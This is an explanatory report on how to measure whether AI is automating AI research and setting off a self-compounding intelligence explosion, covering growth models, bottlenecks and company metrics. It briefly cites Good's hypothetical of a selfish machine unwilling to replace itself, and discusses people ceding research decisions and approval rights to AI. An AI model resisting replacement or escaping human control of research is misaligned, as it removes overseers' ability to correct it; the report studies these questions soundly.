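# How to tell whether AI is taking over research and setting off a singularity

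## What a singularity claim says and what would have to be observed

In AI, a singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines take over the work of improving machines, each version helps build a better one, and progress speeds up until people can no longer keep pace. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in 1983, and notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity". For decades, people discussed the idea mostly in popular books and on internet forums.

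The question has since become practical, because AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held on this practice in July 2025. Some observers see the practice as the start of a self-improving loop, while others think it is more like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Both camps can point to the same facts, so the claim needs to be stated so that facts could contradict it.

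### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued in a few lines that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Written out in full, the argument has five steps, and each needs its own premise.

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine must be possible, and someone must make it. Good expected one by the year 2000.
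2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine designs machines better than people do. The premise is that design consists of thinking, with no slower ingredient, such as manufacturing or long experiments, to set the pace.
3. The machine does in fact design a better one. It must have the motive and the means, and nobody must stop it.
4. The better machine is a better designer in its turn, and so on down the line. Here every gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in the ability to design intelligence.
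5. The sequence leaves human intelligence far behind. The steps must add up to a large difference, and for an explosion each of them must also be quick.

Good (1962) saw a difficulty with the seemingly trivial step 3, which is that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers groups such reluctance with disasters and deliberate prevention, and makes the whole argument conditional on none of them occurring.

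Most of the dispute concerns step 4. Chalmers calls its premise the proportionality thesis and describes several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may be no better at design. Returns may also diminish. For example, if a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence keeps rising, but only by about 21 percent in total. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), avoiding this outcome requires each improvement in AI's research ability to add enough future research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Economists write this condition as a growth equation.

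The argument also includes a claim about how far the gains spread. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that after the explosion "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". In the 1965 version this follows from the definition of the machine, which surpasses people at everything. Real systems improve unevenly, and one could become excellent at improving AI software while remaining poor at chemistry. Chalmers therefore separates a capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science. Growth in programming ability brings growth in scientific ability only to the extent that the two are correlated, which is not guaranteed.

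He also observes that a system well below human level overall could start the sequence if it were good enough at designing its successor. Anyone who waits for "human-level AI" before looking for the loop may therefore look too late.

### Which singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were conflating three different ideas. The first is accelerating change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, advances in technology lead to further advances, so the future will bring more change than the past did, perhaps smoothly enough to forecast dates. The second is Vinge's event horizon, the idea that we can't predict the future once minds smarter than ours arrive, much as a weak chess player can't foresee a strong player's moves. Vinge wrote in *The coming technological singularity* (1993)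 that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches". The third is Good's intelligence explosion, in which minds improve the technology that produces minds.

Mild versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending a smooth curve can't also hold that the future is unforeseeable, or that the curve will soon turn sharply upward.

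"Classical singularity" below means an intelligence explosion in which machines take over the improvement of machines, gains spread to all fields, and progress keeps speeding up. Neither speed nor intelligence has to reach infinity. The definition covers feedback loops through different parts of the technology. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better AI software alone from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs faster chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays because training a model takes less time than building a factory.

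### The research cycle

AI progress comes out of a research cycle in which people or machines choose a question, design an experiment, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. An experiment might test a change to a training recipe, which is the set of decisions about how to train a model. These include which texts the model learns from, in what proportions, and how strongly each batch of examples adjusts it.

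Suppose a team notices that its model makes mistakes in long calculations, and someone suspects that the training data contains too few long worked solutions. To test this, the team plans two small models, identical except that one gets more worked solutions, and chooses in advance the test that will compare them. Running the experiment means writing the code, finding the chips, watching for crashes and fixing bugs. The altered model calculates better but writes slightly worse, so the team has to judge whether either difference exceeds the ordinary variation between training runs, and whether test questions had slipped into the training data. It then decides whether to drop the idea, adjust the proportion of worked solutions or repeat the experiment on a larger model, where many promising changes fail. A change that continues to work goes into the developer's next model, which replaces the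 current one in the developer's own research.

Toner and colleagues divide such work into scientists' tasks, like forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and engineers' tasks, like writing the code and keeping the run going. In mid-2025 AI seemed to help most with engineering. In a project the following spring, AI agents did scientists' tasks as well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the project in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, while two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the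 result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

### Helping, improving once, and improving the improver

The same example shows the difference between three things that people often confuse. If an AI writes the code for the experiment, it helps the team get its answer sooner. If the AI discovers the change to the recipe, and the new model is better at arithmetic, an AI has improved an AI system once. For recursive self-improvement, the new model must also be better at finding the next change. A model that has only become better at arithmetic may be no better at research, and then the process stops after one improvement.

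*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a process in which improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Greater participation by AI or a better component does not demonstrate this. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Agents already make training and other processes more efficient, but the research that produces those gains has not become more efficient. Recursion requires the research process itself to become more productive.

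In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an AI system is getting better at making improvements. *ReSI* (2026) gives the example of AIDE², a system that rewrites AI research agents. Each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, so the process is recursive in form, but it would still take a comparison to show that later agents find improvements more readily than earlier ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), using a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, calls improvement within a fixed method "weak" and calls it "strong" only when the system's ability to improve has itself improved. The paper, from July 2026, found no deployed system that had convincingly reached the strong level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak loops, with people still involved, are arguably already running.

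Much of the research literature concerns something even more modest. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, usually with a person checking the results. Very few describe a system that also rewrites its own standard for improvement.

The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation with no human intervention, and Anthropic uses the term similarly. This report uses it more broadly, to mean that AI develops better AI that is in turn better at developing AI, whether or not people take part. How much people contribute, and at which stage, is then a separate question.

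### Three statements that observation could test

If a classical singularity were under way, AI's share of research would be rising and human input (the labour, choices and checks that people still contribute) would be falling. Both are necessary, because AI's share can climb from 50 to 90 percent while people work exactly as much as before if the total amount of research grows fivefold. The claim would be stronger if, over a series of comparable projects, people spent fewer hours and made fewer decisions, including decisions about what to study, with each new generation of models. It would be weaker if human hours per finished result held steady because people had moved from writing code to checking it. Anthropic has already had a similar problem, with human review becoming a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

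Gains would also transfer, raising performance in other fields without separate work there. If a developer's models discovered a training method on programming problems, and the resulting model planned chemistry experiments better without any added chemistry training, that would be evidence of transfer. If chemistry improved only after the developer had bought chemistry data and built chemistry exercises, that would be evidence against it. Some current training proceeds field by field. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a 10-billion-dollar industry that hires experts to turn single workflows, some as specific as the cross-border leveraged buyout, into practice environments for AI agents. Leading developers buy these environments by the thousands. A model can become broadly capable this way, but only through separate work in each field.

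Finally, successive generations would arrive sooner or bring larger gains. Several generations in a row with shrinking intervals, each gaining at least as much as the last on one unchanging scale, would support the claim, especially if the developer's staff and stock of chips had grown little. Shorter intervals with proportionally smaller gains would count against it, because a company that makes a third of the gain in a third of the time is progressing no faster. Even a real speed-up would not establish its own cause. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, current evaluations measure components of the loop but do not identify how a better AI researcher changes the productivity of later AI development.

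### Why the claim needs a quantity and a baseline

The claim that "AI is accelerating" is neither true nor false until someone says what is growing and which period it is being compared with. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who argues for scepticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, requires a singularity claim to specify a quantity and assert both that its growth accelerates and that this acceleration leads to a break in human history.

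Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a score goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years. The yearly gain grows in points but stays at 100 percent, and on a logarithmic scale the scores form a straight line. Chalmers concedes that any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument succeeds almost certainly has a rescaled version on which it fails. Anyone claiming a singularity therefore has to choose a unit that means something outside the test, such as hours of skilled human work, before looking at the curve.

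A baseline is the earlier period used for comparison. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The baseline is 2024, but the quantity is lines of code, and Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A more relevant finding, which invertedpassion relays from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is that the rate of progress in AI research at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025. The baseline here is the rate before that date.

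One doubling does not establish that another will follow. Thorstad notes that world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing so fast that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Showing that acceleration is continuing requires measuring the same quantity over several successive periods, from a baseline that wasn't chosen for being unusually slow.

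## How compounding progress differs from fast progress

A model can make researchers more productive without making each round of research faster than the last. Economists study research in general with an equation that shows when such gains compound.

### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, in the sense of how little computing power a model needs to perform at a given level. A doubles when half the computing power does the same job. Let E be research effort, the combined work of all the people and machines improving the software. A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 relates the two:

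growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k fixes the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. λ is probably lower than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. When β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same effort.

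As long as people do the research, a company has to keep adding effort for A to grow steadily. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to sustain their growth.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

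growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows but never stops. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. This ratio is also the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

The difference λ − β determines how quickly the doubling times change. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so with a difference of 0.2, every doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next ones take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to a finite time, 1/(1 − 0.87) or about 7.7 times the first interval, so the equation in this example gives infinite software quality after 46 months. Real software has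 physical limits, and as it approaches them, β must rise and the acceleration must end.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings, in multiples of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20.2 |

Two fields with the same r can accelerate at different speeds. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is again 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first. So when research work is hard to divide up, that delays an explosion even where it doesn't prevent one.

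Progress can also be extremely fast without compounding. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine that full automation has cut the doubling time of AI software to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, which they guess is similar to the current yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined. If r is 3, the first doubling also takes 30 days, but the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

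### How much data the test needs

A ratio of 0.87 between consecutive doubling times is hard to tell from a ratio of 1. If each measured doubling time has a random error of about 20 percent, the ratio has an error of about 28 percent, more than twice the expected shortening of 13 percent.

A trend over several intervals is more informative. If researchers fit a straight line through the logarithms of n successive doubling times, the standard error of its slope is

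σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

where σ is the error in a single measurement. Compounding at this rate predicts a slope of −0.14, and steady growth predicts zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 percent level, the predicted slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That takes six doubling times if the errors are 20 percent, and eight if they are 30 percent. Researchers who must estimate the size of the errors from the same few points need one or two more.

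Six doublings make the software 64 times better. If λ − β is 0.2, more than half the time to the point where modeled progress becomes infinite has passed by then. A statistical test of the trend alone would therefore produce a result late, which is a reason to estimate r directly.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r before research is fully automated, because the same equation applies to research by people. When software and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, but the last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation.

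| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition figure is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its 90 percent range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about the figure for algorithms in general, which is a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by 7 percent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

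They then adjust the estimates upward. Adding separate gains, such as better prompting or faster operation, to those from better training methods might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. Their best guess is then roughly 1 to 4. Holding the stock of chips fixed lowers this to about 0.5 to 2. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, cite a similar estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent.

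These ranges extend well above and below 1, so they don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The data also has weaknesses. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in their quality. Its image recognition study measured the cost of training a model, but the loop depends on the cost of running AI researchers. The two upward adjustments are judgements, and together they could quadruple r. If they are wrong, the case for acceleration rests on a few estimates close to 1.

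Growth in computing power may also have distorted the historical estimates. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Each increase in scale may also have made new easy ideas available, and these would run out if the number of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson discuss both problems and try to allow for them by reducing the estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

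Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models take months to train. If each doubling requires a new model, the doubling time can't fall below that. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training run. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut the run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, though they consider the question open.

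### When people still do part of the work

The loop described so far contains no people. If AI does a share s of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, research can speed up by at most

1/(1 − s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80 of them. Even if the AI finishes instantly, 20 days of human work remain, so the project is only five times faster. The maximum speedup is 10 times if AI takes over 90 percent of the work, 20 times at 95 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. The speedup is smaller if the AI takes time to do its share. For example, if it does 90 percent of the work ten times faster than people did, the whole project is 5.3 times faster.

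The share of research that AI has taken over must be measured by the time the tasks took people. If coding used to fill 30 percent of researchers' time, an AI that writes 90 percent of the code has taken over only 27 percent of the research. That can speed up research by a factor of at most 1.4.

Research cannot keep accelerating if the limit on its speedup is fixed, but successive generations of models can raise that limit. If each generation halves the share of the work that humans do, from 50 percent to 25 and then 12.5, the limit rises from 2 times the original speed to 4 and then 8. Research can keep speeding up in this way until some remaining human task cannot be automated. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on a field's speed depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

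The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls on the part that AI can't improve. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. An example is code that makes chips run faster, but if such code already achieves half of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency.

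There is some evidence that AI agents run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and further spending on them continued to produce gains. This was only one task, the agent's curve came from a single run, and newer models may well get further.

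### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI research uses chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million additional researchers on the same chips will mostly wait in line. If clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, the loop can continue. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the question with a standard formula for combining two inputs:

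F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is the combined labour of people and AI, and γ sets their relative weight. F takes the place of E in the growth equation. The most important number is now σ, the elasticity of substitution (not the measurement error above), which describes how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra labour achieves nothing unless computing power also grows. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the product K^γ × L^(1−γ).

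With computing power fixed and AI supplying the labour, sustained acceleration requires a different condition in each case:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must exceed β, because labour supplies only part of the effective effort.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that new ideas become easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow a constant number of human researchers to cause an explosion unaided.

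A value of σ below 1 still permits a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the formula with ρ at −0.2, which gives a σ of 0.83. If labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited labour multiplies effective effort by at most 32, which would allow a long period of acceleration before the bottleneck took hold. With a σ of 0.5 the limit is 2, which would allow very little acceleration.

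To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, mostly before AI contributed much to research. They looked at how the ratio of computing power to employees changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. Their 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, so computing power and employees appear to be easy to substitute for each other.

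A second version counts only experiments close in size to the company's largest model as useful input. Because those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the same historical data gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This version therefore suggests that limited computing power would stop an explosion, while the first suggests that it need not.

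The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate, for the same company and year, that experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing power and final training runs took 10 percent. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not harm the estimates, but if it changed over the years, both could be invalid. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the second calculation, which makes its close fit to the data less impressive.

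Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and extrapolate from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, this doesn't ease the shortage, because the same algorithms improve the largest model in proportion, and an experiment near that model's scale still needs as large a share of the chips. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest model.

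Some algorithmic improvements may also help only in large training runs, in which case they would add little if the number of chips stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large runs more than small ones. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because computing power was growing, and that AI working with a fixed number of chips might look for methods suited to small runs.

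### Two models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when models improve, whatever the mechanism, so they don't have to choose a value of σ. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling training computing power has added about 4.5 points on this scale.

Software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year in the data, so r is set at 1. Progress would then accelerate without additional staff or chips if each point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent, which means that research effort must at least double each time software efficiency doubles.

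Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

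The 9 percent is probably too high. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up engineers doesn't raise research effort by the same factor, since research also needs computing power. And the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The threshold is at least as uncertain. One of the estimates the authors list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. The conclusion that progress is not yet compounding therefore depends on which estimate of software progress one accepts. In an accompanying note, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

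Progress in other sectors can also speed up the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others. Better software might help design better chips, for example, and those chips would speed up software research. Higher output also funds further research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no sector could grow explosively alone. In the paper's simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as task automation advances fast enough.

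The result depends heavily on that condition, which assumes that the human part keeps shrinking. The simulation shows what follows from a set of assumptions about automation, and we need observations to tell whether they hold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also find acceleration more likely when they include more of the technology. They estimate r at around 4 for chip design and put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip design combined, and 90 percent when robots build the chips as well. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other deliberate limits.

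### Three patterns in the data

The growth equation predicts different outcomes for a single improvement in research productivity, a lasting increase in the growth of effort, and a loop that feeds itself. In the following example, software doubles every six months until a change shortens the next doubling to 3.5 months.

| Pattern | Successive doubling times, in months | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
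| One-off speed-up | 6, 6, 3.5, 4.4, 5.1, 5.5, 5.7 | Research productivity doubles once |
| Steady faster rate | 6, 6, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | Effort grows faster from then on, or AI does all the research and r is 1 |
| Compounding | 6, 6, 3.5, 3.0, 2.7, 2.3, 2.0 | AI does all the research and r is above 1 |

In the top row, λ and β are both 1, and effort otherwise grows as before. Researchers remain twice as productive, but progress speeds up only temporarily because they reach the harder ideas sooner. The growth rate gradually returns to its old value, leaving progress six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

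On a logarithmic scale, the one-off speed-up shifts the line up, after which it runs parallel to its old course. The steady faster rate gives a straight, steeper line, and compounding makes the line bend upward throughout. All three begin alike, so a single doubling of the pace, like the one reported at Anthropic since October 2025, is compatible with any of them. A few more intervals would reveal a one-off speed-up, since its intervals of 4.4 and 5.1 months are well above 3.5. Telling compounding from a steady faster rate takes the six to eight intervals calculated above.

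Even a long series of shrinking doubling times is weak evidence about the future, as the slowdown in world population growth showed. It is also possible to miss compounding progress early on, when doubling times have barely begun to shrink. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a system can begin to amplify its own improvements before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without such amplification.

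Doubling times also depend on staff and chips. If a company starts buying chips faster, its doubling times may shorten even if AI does none of the research. A test of the software loop therefore has to remove the effect of additional people and computing power, then check whether the remaining growth rate still rises as software improves. With λ − β at 0.2, that rate should rise by 15 percent for each doubling of A. A test of the wider economic loop would include the effect of chips that a company buys with revenue from better models, because those purchases are part of the feedback.

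This correction requires figures that companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share itself, so readers can't tell whether AI supplied a large part of the company's research effort or a small but fast-growing part.

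## Measuring how much of the research AI does and how much people still do

AI companies have published a fair number of figures on how much of their research AI does, but very few on how much work people still do. An assessor needs both, because AI's share can rise even if people work as much as before.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The lead author works at GovAI, which researches AI governance. Some of the metrics are tests of models or surveys about productivity, and others concern how well people supervise AI. Six relate directly to how much work inside a company has passed from people to AI.

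### What a company could count

The most direct measure is how researchers spend their time. Software on their computers would sort on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, with separate categories for instructing AI agents and checking their output. If human input were shrinking, the hours spent coding and monitoring per project would fall by more than the hours spent instructing and checking rose. However, Chan and colleagues propose reporting percentages of time, which don't show whether total hours have changed. A researcher who goes from spending 60 percent of their time writing code to spending 60 percent checking an agent's code could still be working as many hours as before. The company would also have to report total hours and what those hours produced. The software would still miss thinking that people do away from the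 screen, and it wouldn't measure effort, though an hour of checking unfamiliar code can be more tiring than an hour of writing it.

Headcount is easier to collect. Chan and colleagues would count the researchers on each team and leave out staff who build products, sell them or handle legal work. If a few people with AI could do the work of a large team, a company might employ fewer researchers. But a company can also cut staff because it is short of money, and it can hire while automation is advancing quickly. As long as people do the steps that AI can't, AI helps them complete more research per hour, which makes another researcher worth more to the company. Headcount could therefore keep rising until AI takes over the last of those steps. A growing gap between the most and least productive researchers might be an earlier sign, because it would suggest that some people get far more out of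 AI than others.

A company can also report how it divides its computing power among training, experiments, serving customers and running AI agents for its own staff. If agents were taking over research, the portion used for staff agents would grow faster than the portion used for customers. Comparing the two helps separate automation from the company's general growth. The comparison can still mislead, because customer demand can surge and a more efficient model can do the same research on fewer chips.

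Capital share is the cost of computing as a percentage of all research and development spending. It should rise as companies pay for AI labour instead of human labour. Suppose a company spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on researchers. Its capital share is 80 percent. If it then spends another $1 billion on computing for a larger training run, the share rises to 90 percent, even though AI has replaced no one. An assessor would need a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power to see whether the extra money went to agents or training.

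To measure who controls the research, the people involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing chips among teams, would record what AI contributed. It might have supplied analysis, drafted the options or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes. A rise in the number of recommendations adopted this way would suggest that people were giving up the choice of research direction. Records of working time would barely show this change, because choosing a direction takes few hours. However, staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and a company gains nothing from automating recommendations if they are bad.

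The other measure is a list of what AI may do without human approval, such as changing the code that runs the company's products or starting a training run. If human input were shrinking, the list would grow. The written rules may differ from practice, though, because an action still counts as needing human approval even if the reviewer approves every request within seconds.

Most of these metrics show automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could do nearly all the work while progress is still limited by how quickly people set the direction of research. Giving AI that last task would barely change the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically.

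### A list of research tasks

None of the company-wide measures shows which parts of the research cycle AI has taken over. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed tracking each part separately. The proposal is modelled on O\*NET, an American database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks and that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's closest entry to an AI researcher is too vague for this purpose, listing tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers.

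Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running, for example, includes watching a training run for problems, keeping large groups of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. The list separates two parts of a task where AI could plausibly take them over at very different times.

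Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, while a person directs most of the work and reviews all of it. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it "leads": it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

If people were leaving the research cycle, ratings would rise across the list, including for deciding what to work on. Averaging the ratings into one number could mislead, because AI could lead half of the tasks on the list even if those tasks had never taken up more than a tenth of researchers' time. The ratings are also subjective, and the list describes research as people do it. AIs doing research may not need to write each other summary memos, and Epoch AI notes that future systems might make progress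 in ways that don't resemble current research at all.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and the Codex coding agent, sorted the tokens (pieces of text) that its coding agents produced for researchers into Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence. A decision about what to study next can fit in one sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines, so planning would take up few tokens even if agents did all of it.

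### Code

The best-known figures are for AI's share of code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues put the share at 50 percent of new code at Google, citing parent company Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. The two percentages come from different months, and companies may differ in how they count code that an agent drafted and an engineer then edited.

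People can write more code than before even when AI writes most of it, because the total has grown too. At Anthropic, it has grown eightfold per engineer since 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand. If the engineer now merges 800 and Claude writes 80 percent of them, the engineer still writes 160. Claude's share would have to exceed about 87 percent before the number of human-written lines fell below its old level. The share may well be that high, since the company says only "more than 80%" and one employee mentions not having written any code for about five months, but the two published figures alone don't show that it is.

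The eightfold increase in code also doesn't necessarily mean an eightfold increase in research. If AI speeds up only coding, the limit for partial automation allows eight times as many results only if other work took up no more than an eighth of engineers' day in 2024. If other work took more time than that, either AI has sped it up too, or engineers now produce more code for each result.

Each result probably involves more code than before, because code now takes little effort to produce. According to a guess in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because people would use it to generate a lot of very low-value code. In the discussion of Thomas Kwa's essay about Anthropic's figure, one contributor describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones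 about as often.

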